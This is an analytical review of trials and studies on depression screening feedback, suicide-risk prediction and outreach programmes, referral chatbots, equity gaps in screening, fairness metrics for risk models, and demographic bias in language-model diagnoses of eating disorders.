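The simplest response to a positive screen is to tell the patient the result. *Clinical effectiveness of patient-targeted feedback following depression screening in general practice* (Löwe, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this, GET.FEEDBACK.GP. Patients at 64 German practices filled in an electronic PHQ-9 while they waited to see their GP. Of the 8,129 who completed it, 1,030 (12.7%) scored 10 or more. The trial covered only patients without a current diagnosis of depression.

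The researchers randomly assigned these patients to three groups: one where nobody received the result, one where only the GP did, and one where both the GP and the patient did. *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care* reports that study staff handed out the results in closed envelopes and allowed time to read them before the consultation. The GP's letter warned that a screening result is not a diagnosis and recommended further assessment. The patient's letter explained depression and suggested raising the result with the GP.

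After six months, average PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 4.15 points in the group without feedback, 4.19 points where only the GP knew the result, and 4.91 points where the patient knew it too. The differences were not statistically significant. Most screening software follows the GP-only arrangement, since it sends a score to the doctor. GPs in that group had the score just before seeing the patient, and the average fall was 0.04 points larger than in the group without feedback.

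Because all three groups improved, comparing scores before and after can mislead anyone who evaluates such software. People who score 10 or more are often having an unusually bad fortnight, and many feel better six months later whatever their doctor does. A practice that made this comparison for its flagged patients would see an improvement of four or five points and could easily credit the software with it.

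Telling patients as well as GPs may have helped a little. Patients improved by 0.77 points more than with no feedback, with a confidence interval from 0.07 points worse to 1.60 points better. According to the trial's official report, they also had less severe physical symptoms, rated communication with their doctor more highly and received more offers of psychotherapy. The researchers examined many secondary outcomes, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but the evidence for better communication was very strong (p < 0.0001). A letter that prompts patients to speak up seems to help communication with their doctor more than it helps their depression.

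The researchers had reason to hope for more because in an earlier trial, DEPSCREEN-INFO, heart patients who received their own results were slightly less depressed after six months than those whose results went only to the cardiologist. The letters to these patients also gave contact details for the local university's psychosomatic clinic, according to *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening*. However, that trial took place at a single centre and included people whose depression was already known.

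### Feedback with no doctor involved

DISCOVER, a trial by some of the same researchers, tested fully automated feedback. The researchers advertised a study of "stress and psychological well-being" across Germany, and 4,878 adults completed the PHQ-9 online. Of these, 1,178 scored 10 or more and had not been diagnosed with or treated for depression in the past year.

The website gave a third of them no result. Another third saw a standard message with the result, advice to see a professional, a link to make an appointment and information about treatment. The remaining third saw a version that mentioned their symptoms and was tailored to their health insurance and location.

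*The efficacy of feedback after depression screening* (2024) reports the results of the trial, which the German Research Foundation funded. After six months, average depression scores had fallen by 3.4 points without feedback, 3.5 with standard feedback and 3.7 with tailored feedback (p = 0.72). The groups did not differ in how many people sought help or started treatment.

*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025), a further analysis of the trial, reports that 95% of those offered feedback opened it. Of those who opened it, 62% downloaded it, but only 33% clicked on any link or pop-up in it. It also reports that 63% of the participants who had a telephone SCID interview met the criteria for major depression.

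In *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?*, Klee, Sikorski and colleagues (2025) found that, among the 871 participants with complete data, 23% of those who received no feedback had started psychotherapy or an antidepressant six months after screening, compared with 28% of those who received standard feedback and 29% of those who received tailored feedback. This difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, feedback brought five or six more people in every 100 into treatment. If one in eight of those additional people improved because of treatment, fewer than one person in every 100 given feedback would be better off.

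People's beliefs about their symptoms were more closely linked to starting treatment than the feedback was. Of those who thought they were depressed, 36% started treatment, compared with 20% of those who answered "no" or "maybe". People who expected treatment to help were also more likely to start it, even after adjustment for symptom severity. A good conversation with a doctor might change both beliefs, but Klee and colleagues only observed them, so it is unclear whether changing them would lead people to treatment.

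Interviews with 26 participants give some idea of why so little happened. *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback* (Sikorski, 2025) reports that people in all three groups described recognising their symptoms, often while answering the questions and before seeing any result. Some felt relieved or less alone, and others felt overwhelmed. Every participant in DISCOVER filled in the questionnaire. If doing so makes people think about their mood, the group without feedback also received part of the intervention, which could hide a benefit of screening.

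Automated feedback costs almost nothing to send, so even a tiny benefit might justify it. In *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening*, Kreis, König and colleagues (2025) added up participants' medical costs and the cost of their lost working time. Neither total costs nor quality-adjusted life-years differed significantly between the groups.

### Whether the feedback did harm

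Critics of online screening worry that it frightens people and leads doctors to treat those who are well. The analysis of potential harms in DISCOVER tested both claims with data from 948 participants. The researchers counted participants whose SCID interview had not found major depression as misdiagnosed if a professional had diagnosed them with depression or burnout, and as mistreated if they had started treatment for depression.

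| Share of participants | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosed within 6 months | 4.9% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Mistreated within 6 months | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Depression worse at 1 month | 5.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Depression worse at 6 months | 4.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| More troubled by symptoms at 1 month | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| More troubled by symptoms at 6 months | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
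| Suicidal thoughts worse at 1 month | 12.3% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Suicidal thoughts worse at 6 months | 10.5% | 13.1% | 9.4% |

The only statistically significant difference was in suicidal thoughts. One month after screening, these had become more frequent in 37 of the 300 people who saw standard feedback and 20 of the 312 who saw none (relative risk 1.92, confidence interval 1.14 to 3.24, p = 0.01). "More frequent" means a rise of at least one point on the PHQ-9's question about such thoughts, for example from "not at all" to "several days". The researchers did not measure suicide attempts.

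The result could well be due to chance. The researchers compared each of the two kinds of feedback with no feedback on the eight outcomes in the table, which makes 16 comparisons. If feedback had no effect on anything and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance of at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower. The researchers made no correction for this because they thought it worse to miss a real harm than to report a false one. That is sensible for a safety check, but it means the result needs confirmation from another trial.

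The results for tailored feedback also make it harder to conclude that feedback caused the worsening. The tailored version contained the same core message and was read about as often, yet only 8.1% of the people who received it had worse suicidal thoughts at one month. Perhaps the personal wording made the message less upsetting. But the two feedback groups did not differ clearly, so the trial does not show that tailoring is safe. In the two groups combined, 10.2% had worse suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.4% of those who received no feedback, a difference of borderline statistical significance. By six months the tailored group had the highest rate, which looks more like random variation than a lasting effect of either message.

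The researchers also repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had got worse. The relative risk fell to 1.26 and was no longer significant. This is weak evidence against harm, because counting dropouts in every group as worse moves the ratio towards 1 even when the harm is real.

GET.FEEDBACK.GP showed no increase in suicidality, but its patients were about to see a doctor when they read their results. Someone who learns from a website late at night that they have "significant depressive symptoms" has nobody to ask about it. The researchers suggest that such a message might make people feel hopeless, or that arranging care might overwhelm them. The evidence for harm is uncertain, but automated feedback had no measurable benefit to justify the risk. A service that sends results automatically should at least have a person available to respond.

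### Overtreatment and waiting lists

Overtreatment means treating people who will not benefit, either because they do not have the condition or because they would soon recover anyway. In DISCOVER, feedback did not raise the rate of mistreatment among people without major depression. That is reassuring, but feedback that brings few people into treatment can hardly cause much overtreatment. A system that sends flagged patients straight to a prescriber could cause more.

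The official report on GET.FEEDBACK.GP describes an earlier primary care trial in which patients who screened positive used an interactive computer program that gave them feedback. The program led to more antidepressant prescriptions, but the patients' health did not improve, so judging it by prescriptions alone would have made it look successful.

Klee and colleagues' figures show that overtreatment and undertreatment can occur in the same population. Of the 233 participants who started treatment, 64 (27%) did not have major depression according to the interview, though some of them may have had another good reason for treatment, such as an anxiety disorder. Of the participants who did have major depression, 69% had not started treatment six months later.

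DISCOVER did not measure the other kind of overtreatment, in which a doctor correctly diagnoses and treats a mild case that would have resolved without treatment. This kind may be more common. About half of untreated cases in primary care remit within a year, and patients who recover while taking a drug usually credit the drug.

Patients found through screening also compete with others for treatment places. Based on the figures in the first table, screening 100,000 adults would flag 22,000 and lead about 1,700 to start treatment. Suppose a therapy service can take on 100 new patients a month and already receives 100 referrals a month. If screening adds 20 referrals a month, 240 people will be waiting after a year, and each new patient will then wait 2.4 months longer. Unless the service puts urgent cases first, a severely depressed man whose GP referred him without screening will wait behind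 people with mild symptoms who were flagged by the software.

Roy-Byrne, an American psychiatrist who commented on GET.FEEDBACK.GP, argues that any benefit from screening depends heavily on primary care doctors' time and skill and on access to specialist care. DISCOVER took place in a country where health insurance covers psychotherapy, and even fewer patients might start it where they have to pay for it themselves.

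### Alerts in the consultation

Many systems alert the doctor during the visit so that the risk score is seen. Doctors who get too many alerts may start dismissing them without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of alert at three neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics did not routinely ask every patient about suicide, although some neurological diseases raise the risk.

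A model calculated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days from their medical record. It flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), each with a predicted risk of at least 2%. For about half of these visits, chosen at random, a pop-up window interrupted the doctor. For the rest, the software only showed a warning in a side panel of the record.

Doctors decided to assess suicide risk at 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with only the side panel. A year earlier, without any alert, they had recorded an assessment at 7.7% of visits by patients with similar predicted risks, so the side panel alone does not seem to have increased assessments. The 42% is a high estimate because it counts visits where doctors clicked to say that they would assess the patient. Only about half of those visits, or 22% of all visits with the pop-up, had a written assessment in the notes.

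The trial was not designed to show whether the alerts prevent suicide attempts, and the researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group within 30 days. If 561 patients each had a risk of at least 2%, about 11 or more would be expected to attempt suicide. Some attempts may not have reached the hospital's records, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics.

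Doctors have good reason to stop reading alerts if many of them are about patients who turn out to be safe. At the trial's rate, a GP who sees 30 patients a day would get two or three suicide alerts daily. If the practice also screened for depression and found positives at the same rate as GET.FEEDBACK.GP, the GP would get about four more. These would appear among the warnings about drug interactions and overdue tests that doctors already receive.

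Vanderbilt University Medical Center acknowledges that pop-ups could contribute to alert fatigue and says future studies should examine this. The pop-up was probably at its most effective in the six-month trial, because the alert was new to the clinics and the researchers had trained the staff. A practice could limit the number of alerts by raising the threshold, or send them to someone whose job is to handle them.

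### Contacting patients at risk of suicide

Some American health systems contact flagged patients directly. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) tested two such programmes in four health systems. The study used routine PHQ-9 results to find 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts, about half from mental health clinics and the rest from primary care.

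The researchers offered a third of the patients care management, in which staff checked their risk of suicide and helped them to get follow-up care. They offered another third an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who harm themselves. The skills included mindfulness and slow breathing, and a coach sent reminders. Both programmes ran for up to a year, mostly through online messages. According to the protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the remaining patients continued with their usual care and the researchers did not contact them.

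| Group | Patients | Took an active part | Harmed themselves within 18 months | Hazard ratio (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | | 162 | |
| Care management | 6,230 | 31% | 172 | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) |
| Skills course | 6,227 | 39% | 206 | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |

Care management did not reduce self-harm, and more people harmed themselves after being offered the skills course. The confidence intervals already allow for the two comparisons, so this increase is harder to dismiss as chance than the finding on suicidal thoughts in DISCOVER. But it only just reached statistical significance. The increase was similar for self-harm that led to hospital treatment or death (hazard ratio 1.34) and smaller under a broader definition of self-harm (1.17), and neither result was statistically significant.

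Nobody knows why the skills course might have done harm. Closer contact could have led staff to record more of the self-harm that occurred, but then care management should have had a similar effect. Some patients may have felt that breathing exercises were a poor answer to what they had disclosed, or may have put off seeking other help while they tried the course, but the trial cannot test either idea.

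The care management result weakens the economic case for suicide prediction. In their calculation, Ross and colleagues assumed that a safety plan with follow-up phone calls would cut suicide attempts by 17%. The most favourable effect within this trial's confidence interval was a 16% cut. Although phone calls are more personal than the trial's online messages, the assumption now looks optimistic for the cheapest kinds of outreach.

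Simon and colleagues do not think the results count against identifying patients at risk. They say that these two low-intensity programmes failed, particularly when offered to everyone with frequent suicidal thoughts (Psychiatric News, 2022). The SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* adds that all the patients could already see mental health specialists, so the programmes might do more for people without such care. Both points are reasonable, but messages and online exercises are the kind of response a health service can afford for thousands of flagged patients.

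### REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a more intensive programme, REACH VET, which began nationally in 2017. Each month, a model uses medical records to identify the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator notifies each identified patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts the patient. The clinician may then write a safety plan or arrange more frequent appointments.

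The next table shows how many flagged patients completed each step. The figures come from McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, and from McCarthy's slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

| Share of flagged patients | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
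| Clinician acknowledged it | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Clinician reached the patient | 32% | 61% | 88% |

So a health service can fix the early steps, at least for a small number of patients. The December 2018 figures cover only about 6,600 flagged patients nationwide. The improvement took more than four years, even though the department had a coordinator to follow up with clinicians and a dashboard that showed which patients they had not yet dealt with.

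It is hard to measure whether the programme helps because the model tends to flag people during a crisis, and many of them improve afterwards anyway. McCarthy and colleagues, most of whom worked for the department, therefore made three comparisons at once. They compared patients before and after the flag, flagged patients with those just below the threshold, and the programme's first two years with an earlier period, to which they applied the model retrospectively. The table shows the change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, from the six months before the flag to the six months after.

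| Period | Top 0.1% of risk | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With REACH VET | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before REACH VET | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

The three comparisons together leave 2 points of the 10-point fall attributable to REACH VET, whereas a simple before-and-after study would have attributed all 10 to it. Adjusting for age and sex raised the 2-point estimate to 5, the figure the researchers emphasise. The size of the effect is uncertain because this is a surprisingly large change for two variables and the groups' earlier trends also differed somewhat. Flagged patients also kept slightly more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan.

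The programme has not been shown to save lives. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and found no association between the programme and suicide (hazard ratio 0.92 at 24 months, confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. They also suggest that the programme may work less well for men and for people who use more lethal methods. Both groups make up a larger share of those who die by suicide than of those who survive an attempt.

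*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* reports that the model misses 98.1% of the patients who die by suicide, so even a perfect response to every flag would prevent few suicides among the department's patients. These results apply to the old version of the model. The department introduced a new one in June 2025.

### A trial of the whole system

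A randomised trial can test a model and the response to it together. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the mental health clinics of three American health systems, Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the new system and the clinics adopt it in random order. The researchers can then compare clinics that have the system with clinics still waiting for it, and each clinic with its own past results. They have to allow for changes over time, because visits with the system happen later, on average, than visits without it.

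At these clinics, patients normally answer the PHQ-9, and those who report frequent suicidal thoughts have a fuller assessment. With the new system, a high predicted risk also leads to one, even if the patient skipped the questionnaire or denied such thoughts. Clinicians and patients had worried that a model might lead to coercive or inappropriate treatment, so the flag only prompts the assessment, and the clinician decides what to do next.

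The main outcome is the number of suicide attempts, fatal or not, per 1,000 visits, measured 90 and 180 days after the visit. The researchers will also count how many patients the model identifies that the questionnaire would have missed, and how many of those patients get more care. Enrolment was due to end in July 2025. All the patients already attend mental health clinics whose staff can offer safety planning and therapy, so a fall in attempts there would not show that a GP practice could achieve the same.

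## Who is reached and who is missed

An automated system can work well on average and still do little for some groups. Patients can lose out at four steps: they may have no contact with the system, their data may be incomplete, the score may be less accurate for them, or they may get no care after a flag. The table shows what happens at each step to 100 depressed people in each of two invented groups. Each percentage applies only to people who passed the earlier steps.

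| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Has contact with the system | 90% | 80% |
| Has complete enough data | 90% | 80% |
| Gets a flag | 85% | 75% |
| Gets care after the flag | 40% | 30% |
| People who get care, out of 100 | 28 | 14 |

Group B is only ten percentage points behind group A at each step, but half as many of its members get care. Making the score as accurate for group B as for group A would raise the number of group B members who get care only from 14 to 16.

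### Patients who have no contact with the system

A model that uses medical records can't help people who never see a doctor. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) used records from an Indian Health Service site in the south-western United States. Before 72% of suicide attempts, the patient had visited the service at a time when staff could have asked about suicide. The same was true of only 50% of deaths by suicide (18 of 36), so even a perfect model could not have flagged the other 18 people at a visit.

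A chatbot on a public website can reach people who have not seen a doctor. The main evidence comes from Limbic Access, which helps people in England refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies. It appears when someone opens a service's website. It then collects the details the service needs and gives the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questionnaires. A clinician still carries out the assessment.

A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* covered about 129,400 referrals to 28 services. Fourteen services had introduced the chatbot, and the researchers matched each with a similar service that used an ordinary online form. They compared the three months before the chatbot's launch with the three months after. Limbic's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* summarises the results, and The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* adds figures for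 the matched services.

| Change in referrals | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +15% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary people | +179% | −5% |

Referrals from ethnic minorities as a whole rose by 29% in the services with the chatbot. The overall rise may be slightly larger than the published 15%. Total referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070, or 17.5%, and the published figure seems to come from dividing the increase by the later total. If these services had grown only as fast as the matched ones, they would have had about 3,500 fewer referrals in those three months.

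These results are encouraging, but the study was observational. Services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may have been making other efforts to attract patients. The study also compared only 14 services with 14 others, so its sample is effectively much smaller than 129,400 people. Non-binary people make up a very small share of referrals, so a modest number of extra people produces a large percentage increase. A rise from 100 to 279, for example, would be 179%. Some of the increase among non-binary people could also reflect better recording, if the chatbot asked about gender more consistently than the old forms did.

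Most of the researchers had ties to Limbic, which sells the chatbot. That is a reason to want an independent study, though it doesn't mean the referral counts are wrong.

It is less clear why minority groups responded so strongly. Users' comments offer some clues, though they averaged only 51 characters. People from gender minorities were more likely than others to mention the absence of a human, and Asian and Black users were more likely to write that the process had made them realise they needed help. But Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, points out that the ordinary online form involved no human either, and suggests that people may be less likely to abandon a long list of difficult questions when a chatbot seems to keep them company.

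An American survey fits the idea that some people prefer to avoid a human. *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* found that distressed people who wanted to avoid the label of mental illness were more likely than other distressed people to have used a chatbot. People with this attitude are usually less likely to seek care. However, the effects were small, and the participants were recruited from a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they were probably more comfortable with computers than most patients.

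### Whether the extra referrals led to recovery

More referrals help only if the people referred get better. Sin warns that a chatbot could simply move the bottleneck from referral to the waiting list. The *Nature Medicine* study found no significant effect on waiting times, but it covered only the first three months.

*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) followed 64,862 patients of nine Talking Therapies services. Most of the researchers also worked for Limbic. Among patients who finished treatment, 58% of chatbot users recovered, compared with 27.4% of those who came by other routes, such as a phone call or a GP's referral. Chatbot users also waited five days less for treatment and were less likely to drop out (21.9% against 26.7%).

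A referral form is unlikely to double the recovery rate. Patients chose their own route, and those who used the chatbot needed slightly less intensive treatment on average. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but they had no information on the age, ethnicity or income of patients who did not use it. They also could not measure motivation, which may well be higher in people who refer themselves than in people referred by their GP.

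The study attributes the difference in recovery rates to the chatbot giving clinicians useful information before the assessment. Its figures suggest that this explains less than half of the difference. About 3% of chatbot users gave only the minimum details and skipped the clinical questions, yet their recovery rate was 46.9%, almost 20 percentage points above that of patients who had come by other routes. Only 153 of these chatbot users finished treatment, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that different kinds of people chose each route. Rollwage and colleagues reply that recovery also improved across whole services that adopted the chatbot, which patients' choice of route could not explain. This evidence also comes from the company's researchers.

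The most important question about access is whether the additional Asian, Black and non-binary patients recovered as often as other patients, and the study is missing the demographic data needed to answer it.

The fullest independent appraisal is NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). By then, about 40% of Talking Therapies services were using the chatbot Limbic Access. NICE allowed the NHS to use it and a similar chatbot, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, for three years while the companies gather more evidence. It noted that most of the existing evidence came from the companies, and asked for comparisons between patients who use the chatbots and those who use other routes.

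NICE also found little evidence about people who cannot use the chatbots. In its survey of 433 people, 82% were willing to use digital technology before an assessment, but everyone surveyed had already used Talking Therapies. NICE concluded that the chatbots were unlikely to disadvantage anyone as long as services keep their other referral routes open.

### Patients whose data are incomplete

Sattler (2024) found differences between patients who answered the PHQ-9 questionnaire online before a visit and those who answered it at the clinic. The study examined the records of 1,683 patients who had reported thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. They came from 33 clinics in Northern California that had begun sending the questionnaire to patients before their visits.

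Hispanic and Latino patients had 40% lower odds of answering online than other patients (odds ratio 0.6). The study's wording, "40% less likely", overstates the gap. If half of the other patients had answered online, an odds ratio of 0.6 would mean that 37.5% of Hispanic and Latino patients had, which is a quarter less. Patients with Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people aged 65 or over, also had lower odds of answering online than those with private insurance (odds ratio 0.64).

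All 1,683 patients in the study had answered the questionnaire, either online or at the clinic. The study could not count people who never answered. The clinic form was an important backup, particularly for Hispanic, Latino and older patients. A practice that sent the form online and stopped offering it in the waiting room would lose more of these patients than of others. Sattler also reports that sending the form in advance greatly increased the number of completed questionnaires, so the online form is worth having.

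A programme can reach more people in every group and still widen the gap between groups. *Language-Related Differences in Prenatal Depression Screening Uptake in the USA Midwest, 2019–2024* (Luff, Noah and colleagues, 2026) covers 92,063 pregnancies in one large health system. The table shows the probability that a patient had a depression questionnaire on record, adjusted for age, ethnicity, insurance and other differences.

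| Preferred language | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 82% |
| Spanish | 51% | 72% |
| Another language | 46% | 65% |

In 2019 the three groups were about equal. By 2024, speakers of languages other than English and Spanish were 17 points behind English speakers. The health system often sent the questionnaire through its patient website, which was available only in English until it added Spanish in 2023. Patients in the study preferred 74 languages in all. The PHQ-9 has official translations into more than 50 languages, but researchers have not tested all of them for accuracy.

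Other data suggest that depression screening can vary by language, age and income even where it does not vary by race. *Telemedicine and Depression Screening After the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic* examined 57,301 American visits in 2020 and 2021. Screening did not differ by race or sex after adjustment. Patients who preferred Chinese, Spanish or another language were less likely to have been screened than English speakers. People over 75 were less likely to have been screened than young adults, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes, were less likely than the privately insured. Patients seen by phone or video were less likely to have been screened than those seen in person.

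Dialect can cause problems even for fluent speakers. If speech recognition software was trained mostly on other accents, it will make more mistakes in the transcript, and a language model will then assess words the patient never spoke. A typed chat avoids transcription errors, but misunderstandings can still occur. NICE warns that chatbots may misinterpret people who speak English as an additional language, and that a translated question may not make sense in another culture.

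A typed chat is easier than a phone call for someone who is deaf, and it lets a person with severe social anxiety avoid speaking to a stranger. But NICE notes that people with severe physical disabilities may need adaptive equipment that the chatbots don't always support, and that people with low motivation or cognitive difficulties may give up before the end. Low motivation and poor concentration are symptoms of depression, so some of the most severely ill patients may never finish the assessment. People living with a violent partner may also avoid typing anything about their mental health into a shared phone.

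Data can also be complete but biased. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of being described negatively at least once in their medical notes. A model trained on such notes could learn from these descriptions as if they were symptoms.

### One threshold, two groups

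Even with complete data, a model can be less accurate for one group because doctors have diagnosed that group less often. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are depressed, and the same signs predict depression in both. Doctors have recorded 80% of the cases in group A but only 40% in group B. A model trained on these records learns the risks in the last two columns.

| Signs of depression | People in each group | Depressed | Risk learned, group A | Risk learned, group B |
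|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 50 | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate | 200 | 40 | 16% | 8% |
| Few | 700 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

With a threshold of 10%, the model flags everyone in group A who has strong or moderate signs and finds 90 of the 100 depressed people, a sensitivity of 90%. In group B, where the patients are equally ill, it flags only those with strong signs at the same threshold and finds 50 of 100, a sensitivity of 50%.

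Testing the model against the same records would not reveal the error. The model would appear well calibrated, because exactly 20% of people in group B with strong signs have a recorded diagnosis.

Removing group membership from the model would solve the problem in this example. The model would then learn the average of the two groups' risks, 30% for strong signs and 12% for moderate ones, and would find 90 people in each group. This fix is harder with real records because postcode, preferred language and number of visits can all reveal a patient's group. A threshold of 5% for group B would also work, but choosing it would require knowing how much depression the doctors had missed.

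### Suicide models and race

In an early test of this kind of inequality, Coley and colleagues found in 2021 that two models for predicting suicide were less accurate for Black, American Indian and Alaska Native people, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021). One model used logistic regression and the other a large set of decision trees. Both performed well in patients overall, so an average would have hidden the difference in accuracy.

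Results from newer studies are more mixed. Haroz and colleagues tested two existing models on 331,588 visits by 13,761 patients, 94% of whom were American Indian or Alaska Native. A primary care model from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems, predicted suicide attempts within 90 days with an AUROC of 0.81. A model from Vanderbilt University had an AUROC of 0.68, hardly better than the 0.66 for the site's existing screening. The first model did well even though American Indian and Alaska Native patients accounted for only 1.1% of the visits in its original test data.

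The better model could find more people than the existing screening. To identify 35% of the attempts, staff would have had to assess 50 patients for each true case with the model, compared with 39 with the screening. But the screening could not identify much more than 35% of the attempts, and it identified none of the deaths. The model could identify 70% of the attempts if staff assessed 123 patients for each true case.

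The same network's primary care model did worse in Massachusetts, where *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found an AUROC of only 0.67. About 85% of the visits there were by White patients. The model may have done worse partly because this study included only patients with a mental health diagnosis, who are harder to tell apart than patients in general. Still, the two results suggest that the racial make-up of the original data does not reliably predict where a model will fail, so a health service has to test the model on its own patients.

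It can be hard to test how well a model works for a small group. Josselyn and colleagues found lower sensitivity for Black and Hispanic patients, but their primary care test data contained only one Black patient who had attempted suicide. With one case, sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. A hospital with so few cases can't show whether its model is fair, and would have to pool data with other hospitals.

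*Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks*, a 2026 study of people with PTSD who had received opioids, found similar error rates for Black and White patients. But some models perform worse for women than for men. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, where 92% of the patients were men, a newer model had an AUROC of 0.62 for men and 0.56 for women. An older type of model was no better than guessing for women (0.49). Adding information about patients' social circumstances improved predictions somewhat more for women than for men, which suggests that the standard records had left out more of the information relevant to women's risk.

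Researchers often don't make such comparisons. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 prominent papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19, and none had evaluated a formal measure of fairness.

### Why two measures of fairness conflict

Researchers commonly test whether a model treats groups fairly in two ways. They compare calibration, to see whether a given score means the same risk in each group, and error rates, to see whether the model misses the same share of ill people and wrongly flags the same share of well people in each group. An imperfect model generally cannot pass both tests when depression is more common in one group than the other.

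The conflict is easiest to see with a test that only flags people or clears them. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B are depressed.

| | Prevalence | Depressed people flagged | Well people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, with the same error rates | 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Group B, with the same PPV | 10% | 80% | 8.9% | 50% |

If the error rates are equal, a flagged patient has a 50% chance of depression in group A and a 31% chance in group B. A doctor who treats all flagged patients alike will overtreat group B. If a flag instead indicates the same chance of depression in both groups, people in group A are more than twice as likely as people in group B to get a false alarm.

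A model that gives probabilities has the same problem. Let p be the prevalence in a group, x the average predicted risk among its depressed members, and y the average among everyone else. If the model is calibrated, the average prediction for the whole group equals the prevalence:

px + (1 − p)y = p

This can be rearranged as

p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is also the same, and so is the prevalence. So when prevalence differs, either the depressed people or the well people must get different average scores in the two groups. The only exception is a perfect model, which gives every depressed person a score of 1 and everyone else 0.

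Which measure matters more depends, like the choice of threshold, on what happens after a patient is flagged. Equal sensitivity seems the better aim if the flag leads to a phone call, and equal PPV if it leads to a drug with side effects.

Before accepting a trade-off between the two kinds of fairness, researchers should check that the difference in prevalence is real. In the earlier example, 8% of group A and 4% of group B had a recorded diagnosis, but the true figure was 10% in each group, so a model trained on interviews could have met both kinds of fairness.

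### Language models and eating disorders

A language model's diagnosis can also change when only the description of the patient's background changes. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 short case descriptions that varied the patient's sex, race, age, income, command of English and place of residence. Half described clear cases of anorexia. The other half were ambiguous, with signs such as weight loss, poor appetite and social withdrawal that could also indicate depression. Ten models had to name the single most likely diagnosis.

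In the clear cases, the models almost always diagnosed anorexia, whoever the patient was. The ambiguous cases gave very different results.

| Patient in the ambiguous cases | Diagnosed with depression | Diagnosed with anorexia |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Black | 62% | 15.6% |
| Latino | 71% | 7.4% |
| Low income | 46.1% | 20.1% |
| High income | 40.4% | 27.2% |

In McCalla and colleagues' results, the percentage of Latino patients diagnosed with depression was just under three times that of White patients. They report that Latino patients were over nine times more likely to get this diagnosis, but that figure is a ratio of odds. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients. Limited English had a smaller effect, raising the odds of a depression diagnosis by 22%. Asian patients were the most likely to be diagnosed with anorexia (46.4%).

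Such a bias could harm patients in general practice. For example, a Black teenager with anorexia might get treatment for depression while continuing to lose weight.

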